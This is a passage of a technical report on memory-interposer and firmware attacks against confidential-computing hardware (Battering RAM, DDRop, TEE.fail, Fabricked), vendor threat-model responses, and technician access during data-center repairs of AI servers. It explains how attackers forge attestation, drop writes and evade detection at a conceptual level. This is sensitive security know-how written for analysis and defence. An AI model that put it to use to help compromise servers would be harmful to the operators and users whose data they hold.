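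Processors also keep recently used data in on-chip caches, where an interposer cannot capture it. The researchers forced this data out of the caches so that it would travel over the bus. They also controlled when the protected program ran and paused, to match its steps to their recording. Both techniques require administrator-level control of the host, which a TEE is supposed to withstand.

On a host without remote login, a technician fitting the same board would lack that control and could see roughly a sixteenth of the memory traffic, chosen by chance. Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail worked under those conditions. Some information would still leak. The 2019 study found that the memory controller reorders requests only within tens of bus cycles, too short a window to hide which addresses a program uses. It also raised the possibility of learning something from the pattern of traffic alone.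 A patient observer might do so, though getting an attestation key would be much harder.

The installation is also conspicuous. Fitting the board means removing a memory module, which normally requires shutting the server down, and the operator could detect the slower memory speed by comparing it with the expected value. The *Physical integrity* essay calls interposer attacks loud because someone has to carry equipment past the guards, install it and retrieve the data. It considers a lone insider with privileged software access a quieter threat. Removing remote login deals with that quieter threat, so an insider would have to attempt the louder one. But a repair visit gives a technician a legitimate reason to shut down a machine and change its memory, and 15 minutes is not long for a repair.

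The technician could also try changing what the server runs at startup, which might make an interposer unnecessary. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, malicious boot firmware skipped two steps that should have locked the processor's memory-routing settings. The attackers could then read and alter protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 processors, and AMD has listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well. On a server with no login, verified boot and a block on firmware writes prevent a technician from installing such firmware.

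Remote customers cannot use an SGX or TDX statement to confirm that the host lacks a login. The statement describes the protected program or virtual machine and the state of the processor. It omits the host's operating system because the design assumes that system may be hostile. Chuang and colleagues could modify the operating system and still take a key from a machine with the top grade. An operator who wants customers to rely on the absence of a login has to provide separate evidence about the host's software.

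## Altering memory traffic: Battering RAM and DDRop

WireTap and TEE.fail copied the traffic on the memory bus without changing it. An active interposer sits in the same place, between a memory module and its slot, but it can send a request to the wrong location or stop a write from arriving. The attacker only has to make the processor accept the wrong contents. The processor does the decrypting, so the attacker doesn't have to recognize any ciphertext.

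This is possible because server memory encryption lacks freshness, so old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, as with the outdated bank balance. Instead of putting old data back, the attacker can block the write that would replace it. Suppose a program removes a dismissed employee from an access list by overwriting one line. If the new line never reaches the memory module, the old one stays there and the former employee still has access.

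Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025, made BadRAM's replay of old ciphertext possible again on servers that had the fix. DDRop, disclosed on September 14, 2026, drops writes, so the old ciphertext stays in the module.

### Why servers don't check for old data

To detect an old line, the processor needs a record of the latest version of every line, kept where an attacker cannot change it. A server with a terabyte of memory has about 17 billion lines of 64 bytes. A seven-byte version number for each would take 120 gigabytes, far more than fits inside a processor.

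The usual answer is to keep the version numbers in ordinary memory and protect them with further levels of version numbers, until the last few fit on the chip. If each number protects eight below it, 17 billion lines need 12 levels. Checking one line can then require reading several others. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for protecting memory with less overhead, attributes the slowdown of secure memory to these extra accesses. Intel's older SGX for PCs used this scheme for a small protected area despite the slowdown. *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel discontinued that version of SGX partly for performance reasons.

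*TEE Anchor* names deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, while the DDRop researchers emphasize the lack of freshness. Encrypting with a version number that changes on every write would address both problems, because an eavesdropper would never see the same ciphertext twice and old ciphertext would no longer decrypt correctly. Fixing either problem would require Intel and AMD to change the encryption circuits inside the processor. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for such a fix is not realistic as of 2026.

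### Battering RAM: an alias that appears after startup

Any test that compares two addresses can detect BadRAM's false size record, and Intel's and AMD's startup tests make that comparison. Battering RAM's interposer has switches that can redirect a request while the server runs. With the switches off, it passes every signal through unchanged. In the earlier example of a module with aliased addresses, addresses 3 and 11 would reach separate locations during startup, so the test would find nothing wrong. The attacker could later flip a switch to send requests for address 11 to location 3, and flip it back at any time.

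The board costs less than $50 and works with DDR4 memory. Its designers, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, include several of the BadRAM researchers.

Battering RAM's results were more serious on Intel's processors than on AMD's, the reverse of BadRAM. The Hacker News reported in 2025 that the researchers could read any SGX enclave's data in plaintext and write their own plaintext into it. SGX for servers encrypts all enclaves with the same key, so an attacker can copy a victim's ciphertext and put it back at the same address once that address belongs to the attacker's own enclave. The processor will then decrypt it there. Intel confirmed the read and write access and said that an attacker could use it against SGX attestation keys. A stolen attestation key allows the forgeries described for WireTap. Intel later described both Battering RAM and WireTap as specific to third-generation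 Xeon servers with DDR4.

AMD's SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so ciphertext moved from one machine to another decrypts to noise. Battering RAM instead revived the attack on attestation that AMD had blocked after BadRAM, which let the researchers put a back door into a virtual machine that appeared genuine. The bit that AMD added to its attestation statement after BadRAM would presumably still be set on a server with this interposer, since the server really did pass the startup test.

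The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that Intel and AMD cannot fix this with an update. SecurityWeek also reported that the researchers had published everything needed to build the device. At the time, the attack did not work on servers with DDR5 memory, because DDR5's redesigned command format makes it impractical to redirect addresses this way. The researchers still expected that someone could build an active interposer for DDR5.

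### DDRop: a write that never arrives

About a year later, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google developed DDRop, which they wrote up for the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas TEE.fail had only read data.

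DDRop exploits the error handling in DDR5 memory. A DDR5 module checks the commands it receives for transmission errors. When it finds one, it discards the command and alerts the processor. The interposer causes an error in a chosen write and suppresses the alert, so the module ignores the write and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

Researchers had already altered DDR5 commands for a different purpose, which was to measure how easily DDR5 suffers from Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated use of one row of memory flips bits in neighboring rows. *REFault* (2025), by three of DDRop's ETH Zurich authors, describes a low-cost board that changes commands as they travel and can switch off refresh, the regular recharging that preserves data in memory.

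DDRop's parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labor and development. The board runs at DDR5's normal speed, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker can install it in minutes. They have published the designs and firmware.

### How a missing write corrupts TDX's page tables

A page table translates a virtual machine's addresses into physical locations in the memory modules. If the hypervisor controlled these tables, it could secretly swap one page of a protected machine for another. TDX therefore encrypts each virtual machine's tables with that machine's key and lets only the TDX module, trusted Intel software, edit them.

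When a virtual machine needs another page table, the hypervisor supplies a page of memory and the TDX module fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps its previous contents, which the attacker has prepared so that they decrypt to valid-looking entries. The contents can decrypt properly if the attacker's own virtual machine stored them earlier at the same address, under the key that also protects its page tables.

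For example, all 512 entries in a new table should point to no page. The leftover data might make the first entry point to physical page 9,000, which belongs to another customer. The processor follows the entry as if the TDX module had written it. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time and can map any physical address in the server into the attacker's virtual machine.

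An attacker who reaches another customer's page cannot yet read its contents, because the processor applies the attacker's key to everything the attacker's machine reads or writes. The researchers found two ways to exploit the access anyway.

**Switching a victim into debug mode.** TDX has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's memory. Production virtual machines run with it off, and a single bit in each one's control records holds the setting. The attacker can overwrite the record but cannot choose the result, because the victim's key turns the attacker's data into random noise. Each attempt therefore has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. Three attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, and five about 97%.

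Once the bit is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext through the normal debug interface. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext of the control record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status is unchanged. On an AI server, that memory could include users' prompts and model weights on their way to the GPU.

This works only in TDX's default integrity mode. The optional stronger mode lets the processor detect data written with a different machine's key, which stops the attacker from tampering with the victim's records.

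**Forging a launch measurement.** The attacker starts a virtual machine containing a back door and uses DDRop on that machine's own records to change its launch measurement, TDX's equivalent of the software fingerprint that the BadRAM researchers replaced on AMD. The virtual machine and its control record use the same key, so the attacker can write an exact value. The researchers replaced the measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and the TDX module issued a valid report containing the false value.

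The forgery also works in the stronger integrity mode, because the attacker stays within one key. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that Intel pointed to its multi-key memory encryption, which includes this mode, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It still protects other customers' running machines from DDRop's debug attack, but a remote customer cannot use it to verify that a newly started machine is genuine.

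In this case, a company that sends its model to any machine with the right measurement would give the attacker the weights. Canceling stolen keys wouldn't help, because the attacker hasn't stolen one. Checking that the server belongs to a trusted cloud company might not help either, since the altered server could be in that company's building and sign with its own genuine key. If the server has its own GPU, the attacker might not need to borrow a GPU statement, as the TEE.fail attack did.

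### The more limited result on AMD

DDRop also works on SEV-SNP, where dropped writes make a virtual machine keep using old data. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on AMD as more limited, and De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to have forged attestation only for TDX.

Old data can do damage even without a forged statement. *CacheWarp*, a 2024 attack, used software alone to return parts of an SEV-SNP virtual machine's memory to an earlier state. Researchers used it to log in to a server without authenticating and to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine. CacheWarp exploited a flaw in how the processor handled its caches, while DDRop acts on the memory modules, so a fix for one does not cover the other. An attacker using DDRop would similarly have to find a moment when one missing update changes what a program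 decides.

### What the attacker needs apart from the board

De Meulemeester and colleagues assume that, once the interposer is in place, the attacker controls the BIOS and either the operating system or the hypervisor. This is a fair assumption for testing TDX, but a much larger one for a server that has no remote login and boots only signed software.

The attack relies on that control at almost every stage. The hypervisor starts the virtual machine with the back door, chooses which memory becomes a page table, and copies the victim's data through the debug interface. The attacker also has to drop the right write at the right moment. A technician who installs the board in a locked-down host can do none of this. Dropping writes blindly would probably crash the server, which would harm its owner but reveal little.

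A public cloud is more exposed than a server that runs only its owner's software, because anyone can rent a virtual machine there. A technician working with a customer would have both the interposer and a virtual machine. They would still lack the hypervisor's ability to choose memory pages and its debug interface, and none of the published results were obtained with only this level of access.

Signed startup is a weaker guarantee against an active interposer than against an eavesdropper. Verified boot checks the host's software as it loads, but the software then runs from memory modules that the interposer can reach. In principle, an attacker could drop the host's own writes, for example to stop it from recording a new restriction. They would need to predict which write mattered and get useful data into memory beforehand. Neither Battering RAM nor DDRop demonstrated this, but an operator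 who relies on the absence of a login has reason to consider it.

Control of the BIOS matters at least as much as control of the hardware. Fabricked, the firmware attack on SEV-SNP, silently discarded the AMD security processor's first writes to the table of page ownership, according to Tom's Hardware, and SEV-SNP still reported that setup had succeeded. The effect is much like DDRop's, but Fabricked requires no added board or visit to the server. The attack worked every time, and the researchers used it to turn on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation.

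XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack on the same routing system, in which the attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's checks pass even though important protections remain uninitialized. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

An attacker who controls an AMD server's software has therefore had cheaper and more effective options than DDRop. Owners can fix faults in the routing software with new firmware, but DDRop will keep working until processors check that the data they read from memory is the latest version written.

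### How someone might get to the server

The DDRop paper lists three ways to obtain physical access. Each gives an attacker the hardware, but the attacker may still need help to control a signed host.

| Route | How the board gets in | What a signed host without login still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center insiders | Technicians, administrators or contractors with access to the racks install it | Running the attack software, unless the insider can also get software approved |
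| Supply chain | Someone plants it, or swaps in a modified module, during transit or setup | Running the attack software; changed firmware should also fail verified boot |
| Legal compulsion | Police or a government order access to the hardware | Very little, if the order also makes the operator sign altered software |

An insider is the most obvious candidate. In its announcement of Battering RAM, KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and state surveillance. A government would have the best chance of meeting both requirements, because it might compel the operator as well as enter the building. Removing remote login offers little protection in that case.

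The researchers and the news reports describe both attacks as laboratory work and give no example of their use against a real service. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who used DDRop's debug method would restore the victim's record afterward, and the victim's attestation would show no sign of the attack. The published designs also make the attacks easier to repeat. Shen and Qin observe that attacks on memory generally demand less of an attacker than fault injection, such as disturbing a processor's voltage at a precise moment.

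### Finding an interposer

Both attacks are designed to keep a foreign board from being detected when the server restarts. Battering RAM leaves memory addresses alone until the startup tests have finished. DDRop creates no aliases, so a test for them cannot detect it. It also runs at full speed, unlike TEE.fail, which slowed the memory bus and so left a clue.

The memory's calibration is unlikely to reveal the board either. When a server starts, it adjusts the timing of its memory signals to suit the wiring between processor and modules. Signal Integrity Journal describes commercial test equipment that engineers place between a DDR5 module and its slot. The server calibrates itself with the extra wiring included. It would presumably do the same with an attacker's board, so a normal startup is poor evidence that no board is there.

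Comparing the calibration values with those recorded when the server was new might reveal an interposer. But replacing a faulty module could also change the values, and a repair is when a technician has the best chance to fit an interposer. The operator would have to take a new reading after each repair and know what it should be without an interposer.

Repeating the memory test while the server runs can miss a short-lived alias. If the host tests once a second and an attacker needs an alias for only ten milliseconds, a test at a random moment would have about a 1% chance of coinciding with it. An attacker who controls the host can also see when the tests run. Error logs are no better against DDRop because the processor never receives the alert that it would record.

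The remaining way to detect these attacks is to look inside the machine. They need a board that stays in the server, which someone who knows the normal layout could notice, whereas BadRAM left an ordinary module with a false record. Inspection would be less reliable against the supply-chain version that De Meulemeester and colleagues mention, in which an attacker installs a modified module. The extra circuitry might be part of what looks like a normal memory stick, so the inspector would have to compare it with a known genuine one.

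## Why Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope

An operator can inspect its servers for added interposer boards, but only the chip makers can change the encryption that lets the boards work. Intel and AMD have declined to treat interposer attacks as flaws in their products. The Hacker News reported in 2025 that Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chip makers, gave the same answer about Battering RAM. All three cite their threat models, which list the attackers their products have to withstand and leave out people who tamper with the hardware.

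Intel explained its reasoning most fully in its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM. It said that against someone with physical access, its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection from altered or replayed data. Intel had published those limits in 2021, so it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities. When TEE.fail (Chuang et al.) extended the eavesdropping method to DDR5, Intel said its position had not changed, and AMD referred readers to the threat list in its SEV-SNP technical paper. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media.

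The companies' responses do not follow physical access exactly, though.

| Attack | Physical access needed? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Usually, to alter a memory module | AMD issued a CVE and new firmware |
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Yes | Intel planned no CVE; AMD called Battering RAM out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Yes | Intel kept its position; AMD planned no fix |
| Fabricked, 2026 | No | AMD issued a CVE and new firmware |
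| Running code on AMD's security processor, 2026 | Yes | AMD called it out of scope but released new firmware |
| DDRop, 2026 | Yes | Both companies called it out of scope |

### The limits Intel published

Intel disclosed the weakness in a paper on server SGX, first published in March 2021. In it, Johnson and colleagues at the company compared the server design with the earlier PC design, attack by attack, and stated that the server design gives up integrity and freshness against hardware attackers.

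Intel's engineers also listed an attack in which software changes a memory module's settings so that writes do not last. The PC design caught this attack. The engineers were therefore thinking about lost writes more than five years before DDRop, although they had in mind an attack by software rather than one using a circuit board.

This answers any charge of concealment, but it is less convincing to customers who relied on the general description of the product. The same 2021 paper opens by saying that cloud operators would like to tell their customers, "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data." The operator making that promise also owns the building that houses the servers. In its *Platform Security Report*, Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads," with no exception in the slogan for attacks that use an interposer.

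The researchers judge the technology by such promises. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider." Chuang and colleagues write that TEEs offer users privacy and integrity for their data and correct computation on machines they do not control.

Intel and AMD can reasonably reply that cloud providers do most things to a server through software, which their threat models treat as hostile. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD's model treats even the motherboard firmware as untrusted, because cloud providers control it. The threat models therefore cover a provider's administrator who tries to read a customer's memory from the hypervisor, and a hacker who has taken over the provider's systems. The claim "protected from the cloud provider" is true in all these cases but false when the provider sends someone to the rack,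 and few customers would guess that it has this limit.

### Who guards the building

Intel makes the operator responsible for physical protection and leaves the customer to find out how good it is. It advises anyone who relies on attestation to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting." It adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for those machines.

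Leaving physical security to the operator makes sense when a company runs its own model on its own servers. The company chooses the guards, decides who may open a server, and loses its own weights if it chooses badly. The remaining danger is a dishonest technician, whom building controls can deter or catch.

Excluding physical attacks is a problem for customers who bought the technology to avoid trusting the operator. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) accepted that TEE.fail requires physical access but called this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." He describes a TEE as separating the cloud company that runs the chip, the processor maker that secures it, and the customer who controls the data. If the chip is secure only while the cloud company guards it, running the chip and securing it are no longer separate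 roles.

The ACLU, a US civil liberties organization, applies the same reasoning to WhatsApp's Private Processing. It worries most about an insider at Meta itself, because the company might come under political pressure or a legal order, or its own interests might change. End-to-end encryption exists so that users don't have to trust the company carrying their messages, and the ACLU argues that if they could always trust Meta, they would need no cryptography. It also says the promise that nobody can copy data off the machine does not hold reliably against a well-resourced attacker with access to the hardware.

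Attacks like Battering RAM also require control of the host software, which the ACLU says little about. That would be a serious omission if the attacker were a rogue technician, but it matters much less for Meta, which builds and installs the software on its own servers. The ACLU does not claim that Meta has attacked its own servers, only that users would have to take Meta's word that it has not.

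Readers of Schneier's post defended the chip makers. One of them, Rob Stubbs, argued that the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of what software is running. He said a processor can hardly protect a whole computer from physical attack, and that doing so requires the anti-tamper mechanisms of a hardware security module, a dedicated device for storing keys. The ACLU largely agrees about the engineering, saying that access to hardware can generally defeat the strongest protections anyone knows how to build at Meta's scale. The dispute is mostly about what the chip makers and their customers led people to expect.

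### What earns a CVE

Companies use CVE entries to decide what to patch, but there is no patch for an interposer attack. An entry would therefore mark every affected server as vulnerable until its owner scrapped it. However, many security teams learn about weaknesses mainly through these entries, and a team that never sees one may keep assuming that attestation protects against the server's operator.

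Excluding physical attacks also makes the companies' published vulnerability records look better. Intel boasts in its 2026 report that from 2023 to 2025, AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did. Such comparisons leave out anything that neither company counts as a vulnerability.

AMD also weighs how easy a flaw is to fix, as it did with BadRAM. The company told the press that it considered BadRAM a memory implementation issue, not a vulnerability in its own product, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. The flaw still received a CVE, with a severity score of 5.3 out of 10.

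AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that might let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD placed it outside the threat model but still fixed it as "defense-in-depth," an extra protection that AMD did not consider itself obliged to provide. AMD released the updates between November 2025 and April 2026 and published the bulletin in August.

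Some software attacks are out of scope too. AMD's bulletin *SNPeek* covers a research toolkit of the same name, which measures how much a hostile hypervisor can infer about a protected virtual machine. The researchers' techniques require no physical access to the server, and AMD called them known, documented and outside its published threat model.

AMD could defend all of this as consistent, because its threat model sets a minimum and the company may do more when it can. But a customer cannot tell from the words "out of scope" whether a fix is impossible, expensive or already on its way.

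### The cost of checking for old data

Intel's PC design detected old data with a tree of version numbers, in which each level protects the one below. Johnson and colleagues explain why Intel did not extend this tree to servers. Protecting more memory requires either storing more of the tree on the chip or adding levels to it.

A terabyte is 4,096 times the 256 MB that the PC design could protect. If the number of levels stays the same, the tree's storage on the chip grows in proportion to the memory it protects. So if the smaller tree needed 8 KB on the chip, the larger one would need 32 MB, as much as the shared cache of many desktop processors. Adding levels takes less space on the chip, because each new level lets the tree protect eight times as much memory. Four more levels are enough, since 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 is 4,096.

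The added levels take up ordinary memory. Eight version numbers and a check value fit in one 64-byte line, so the lowest level is an eighth the size of the data it covers, and each higher level is an eighth the size of the one below it.

| Part of the tree | Size for 1,024 GB of data |
|---|---|
| Version numbers for the data | 128 GB |
| Next level up | 16 GB |
| Next level up | 2 GB |
| All higher levels together | About 0.3 GB |
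| Total | About 146 GB |

An operator would be buying roughly a seventh more memory just for this, before counting the check values for the data itself.

The slowdown is harder to accept. Suppose the PC design keeps four levels in ordinary memory and the larger tree keeps eight. In the worst case, the processor fetches eight extra lines to check one, so one read becomes nine. The usual case is much better, because the processor caches the lines it used recently and neighboring data shares version numbers. But if reads need one extra line on average, half of the traffic is bookkeeping, and a server that can move 400 gigabytes a second delivers only 200 of data. Writes add more traffic, because the version numbers have to change too.

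Without the tree, Johnson and colleagues say, only a small delay for encryption remains on each memory access.

This is a good argument against a tree that covers a whole terabyte, but a weaker one against a tree that covers a small region. The programs that handle attestation keys need very little memory, and an area as large as the one in the old PC design could hold them with a tiny fraction of the overhead. Customers' data would remain exposed to an interposer, but it would be much harder to steal a key that can be used to forge statements for other machines. Processor makers would still have to build the circuits for the smaller tree.

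### Cryptographic integrity

Intel offers a level of protection between its default and the full tree. In TDX's default mode, logical integrity, the processor marks each 64-byte line with one bit that shows whether it belongs to a protected virtual machine. The bit stops ordinary software from using the line. In the optional mode, cryptographic integrity, the processor also stores a 28-bit check value calculated from the line's ciphertext, its address and the key. An attacker who changed the ciphertext at random would pass this check about once in 268 million tries.

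The check also fails when one virtual machine's data is read with another's key, or when a line comes from the wrong address. Intel therefore recommends this mode against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with P-cores, Intel's faster type of core. Battering RAM targeted third-generation servers, which do not support this mode.

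Cryptographic integrity does not prevent eavesdropping, because the check value does not hide the repeated ciphertext that WireTap and TEE.fail relied on. It also does not provide freshness, so DDRop could still forge a launch measurement in the stronger mode.

The mode has less overhead than a tree. The 28-bit check values for a terabyte of memory would fill about 60 GB, but the processor stores them in the spare bits that server modules carry for error correction. This leaves fewer bits for error correction, and the processor has to verify a value each time it reads a line. Intel recommends the mode in its statement but does not give the slowdown. An operator worried about technicians still has good reason to turn it on, since it blocks DDRop's route into other customers' running machines.

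### Why an update cannot fix existing servers

Intel and AMD can't add version numbers to memory encryption with a microcode update. Such an update changes how a processor carries out some of its instructions, but a separate circuit encrypts each protected line on its way to the memory modules. That circuit applies the same formula each time and has no input for a version number. Even if Intel or AMD could change the formula, the processor would have nowhere safe to store the root of the tree needed to protect the version numbers.

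Software can make up for part of this. A news passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's post describes a stopgap from researchers, in which a program puts a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data before the processor encrypts them. Because the counter keeps changing, the ciphertext no longer repeats. But the data then takes up twice the space, and someone has to rewrite the program. That might be acceptable for a signing key, but the extra memory would be very expensive for a model's weights, which were a poor target for this kind of eavesdropping anyway.

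Researchers have proposed ways to provide freshness with less overhead, including the SecDDR design of 2022, but none had reached Intel's or AMD's server processors by September 2026. That month, the DDRop attack worked against TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP because all three lack freshness protection.

AMD has started to build physical protection into a different product line. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes the Versal TR family, aimed at defense systems, data-center networking, financial technology and industrial infrastructure. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon with sensors to the back of the main chip. This second piece monitors for physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with it or removes it. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof.

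This shield covers the chip, so it would not stop anyone from fitting a board under a memory module. It does show that AMD will sell protection against physical attack. AMD's older 7-series chips lack the shield. In September 2026, AMD ruled an optical attack out of scope for these chips and advised customers in high-risk settings to consider protecting the hardware themselves with coatings, solid resin around the electronics, or an enclosure that reacts when opened.

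## Technicians and hardware repair: Google's controls between the rack and the machine

Intel and AMD leave physical protection to whoever runs the server. Guards and locks can keep strangers out, but not the technicians who repair the machines.

### One repair from fault to return

If a memory module starts to fail in one of Google's AI servers, monitoring software detects the errors and marks the server as unavailable. Jobs running there get a warning so that they can save their progress and restart elsewhere, according to *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024), which describes the clusters that run Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.

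The offline server then goes through many hours of tests. It contains more than 100 replaceable parts, so software has to work out which one is at fault. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google now uses for this, which identifies the suspect part and prescribes an action. For a suspect processor, the plan is to reseat it (take it out and put it back), then swap it, then swap the motherboard. The server repeats the tests after each action. If it passes, it returns to service. If it keeps failing, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

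A dishonest technician could take advantage of every stage. In most cases, the evidence against them would be a mismatch between two records.

| Stage | What a dishonest technician could do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault and ticket | Cause a fault in a chosen server | The same person often working near servers that fail |
| Opening the rack | Open a neighboring server as well | Door and case sensors that don't match the ticket |
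| Taking the server out of use | Open it while jobs are still running | A case-opening alert from a live machine |
| Replacing the part | Fit an interposer or a doctored part | A second person, a photograph, a check of serial numbers |
| Restarting | Load altered firmware | Verified boot |
| Testing | Rely on tests that look only for faults | Slower memory or unexplained errors |
| Readmission | Use a planted device once real work resumes | A later inspection |
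| Removing the old part | Keep it or sell it | A count of parts removed against parts received |

A technician can steal little during a repair, because the jobs have moved elsewhere and the power is off by the time the case is open. The technician would gain more by leaving behind something that starts working after the server returns to service. Fitting an interposer, for example, looks much like reseating a memory module.

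The tests that follow are a weak check on this. They measure things like temperatures, error rates and connection speeds, which a well-made interposer need not affect. They might detect TEE.fail's slower memory bus, but DDRop's board runs at full speed.

Other companies' tests have the same limit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs in which every repaired server must pass a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's engineers also check a server for silent data corruption (wrong results that cause no crash) before it joins their training pool. They find the faulty chip by comparing the server's GPUs with one another, so tampering with the processor's memory could escape notice.

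Repair records are imperfect too. Wen and colleagues mention that some actions in Google's data were recorded wrongly, and that when someone reseats several parts at once, it is hard to tell which one was at fault. A technician who took out a memory module and put it back without needing to could probably pass this off as ordinary carelessness.

Better diagnosis gives technicians fewer reasons to open a machine. When a server had both memory errors and a slow PCIe link, Google's older rules called for both repairs. The newer software learned to attribute the slow link to the faulty memory module, so it puts the memory repair first. Its designers wanted to save time and parts, and the reduced access is a side effect.

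### Google's controls within reach of a machine

Google uses the term "physical-to-logical space" for the area between arm's length from a racked machine and the software running on it. Google last updated its paper on protecting this area in May 2024 and warns that its systems may change. The paper covers attackers who already have legitimate access to the data center floor. Few people have this access. ServeTheHome, a technology site, reports that Google admits only technicians and engineers who need to be on that particular floor. A Google employee's article is titled *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020).

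Google limits the ways into a machine by removing or disabling exposed ports and locking the remaining ones in firmware. It monitors storage drives for tampering and encrypts their contents. Where the hardware allows, devices must authenticate before they can work in a running machine. Google also puts some racks inside locked enclosures that keep passersby out and can set off alarms.

Access to those enclosures should depend on the job at hand. When Google announced the paper in October 2023, *Building core strength* (Farag and Plybon, 2023) listed "task-based access control", which lets people open an enclosure only for a valid business reason and for a limited time. The May 2024 text lists three controls and omits this one without explanation. Google may still use it, and has good reason to, because a time limit makes a door that is open outside the permitted hours suspicious.

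Each machine's management controller, or a program in its operating system, also sends an alert about a login attempt, a newly inserted device or a tripped sensor on an enclosure. On machines with a hardware root of trust (a chip that can verify the start-up software), Google can check that the controller sending the alert started with genuine firmware.

Google's software then combines these alerts and can act on them automatically. For example, it might treat a rack door alarm together with a signal that someone has opened a machine's case as high risk. In response, programs on the exposed machine can shut down sensitive services and wipe their data. The network can cut off the rack, and the jobs can move to other machines or another data center. Google concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine can't extract data or move on to other systems.

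That conclusion is reasonable for an intruder who opens a working server, provided the sensors trip in time. It is less convincing for a technician on an approved repair, who has to open the door and the case. By then the data is already gone, and any harm comes after the server returns to work. Google does not explain how its automatic response treats approved repairs. An operator could catch someone who opened the wrong server by comparing each alert with the repair ticket, but a case sensor cannot detect what a person does inside the case.

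Google requires a second person to approve risky remote commands, but its published controls include no equivalent for physical work on a server. The closest substitute would be to have a colleague watch the repair, or to photograph the open server and compare the photo with one of a genuine machine.

Altered software is easier to catch than an interposer. Google gives a server the credentials for its production network only if the server is running the intended software and firmware, and it can revoke any machine's identity centrally. A server that came back from repair with altered firmware would therefore be cut off from the others. An interposer changes no software, so a server containing one would still receive its credentials.

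Technicians also handle network cables. Google encrypts traffic between the workloads in its cloud infrastructure, but it grants exemptions to high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside the building's layers of physical security. It doesn't name those workloads, though large AI training jobs would fit. Someone on the data center floor who tapped a cable carrying this unencrypted traffic might be able to read it without opening a server.

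### How often a repair needs hands

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, would have roughly 29 interruptions a day, about 22 of them from hardware.

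Most of these failures don't require a visit. A failed server usually goes through automated repair first and reaches a person only if that doesn't work (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, *AIReSim*, 2026). At IBM, a reset fixed at least 95% of slowed PCIe connections, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers. Ten of the failures produced an NVIDIA error code, and the recommended response to each code was a reset, a reboot or a restart.

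*DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives the clearest count of replaced parts. In a year of running 128 older GPUs, its researchers recorded 58 incidents, and only eight (13.8%) needed a new part. The new parts were five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

For comparison, Zu and colleagues found that 0.08% of the TPU machines in an average Google cluster failed each day. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

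| Basis | Calculation for 12,500 servers | Repairs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's interruptions and the *DumpsterCluster* share needing parts | 12.5 × 2.3 × 0.138 | About 4 |
| Google's TPU machine failures | 12,500 × 0.0008 | 10 |
| IBM's monthly failures, if they are a share of servers | 12,500 × 0.02 to 0.05 ÷ 30 | 8 to 21 |

The estimate of four is probably low, because it leaves out reseats and faults that never stopped a training job. The other estimates may be high, since a reset would fix some of the failures. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day, which would raise the estimate of four to 11. Ten repairs a day is therefore a fair working figure.

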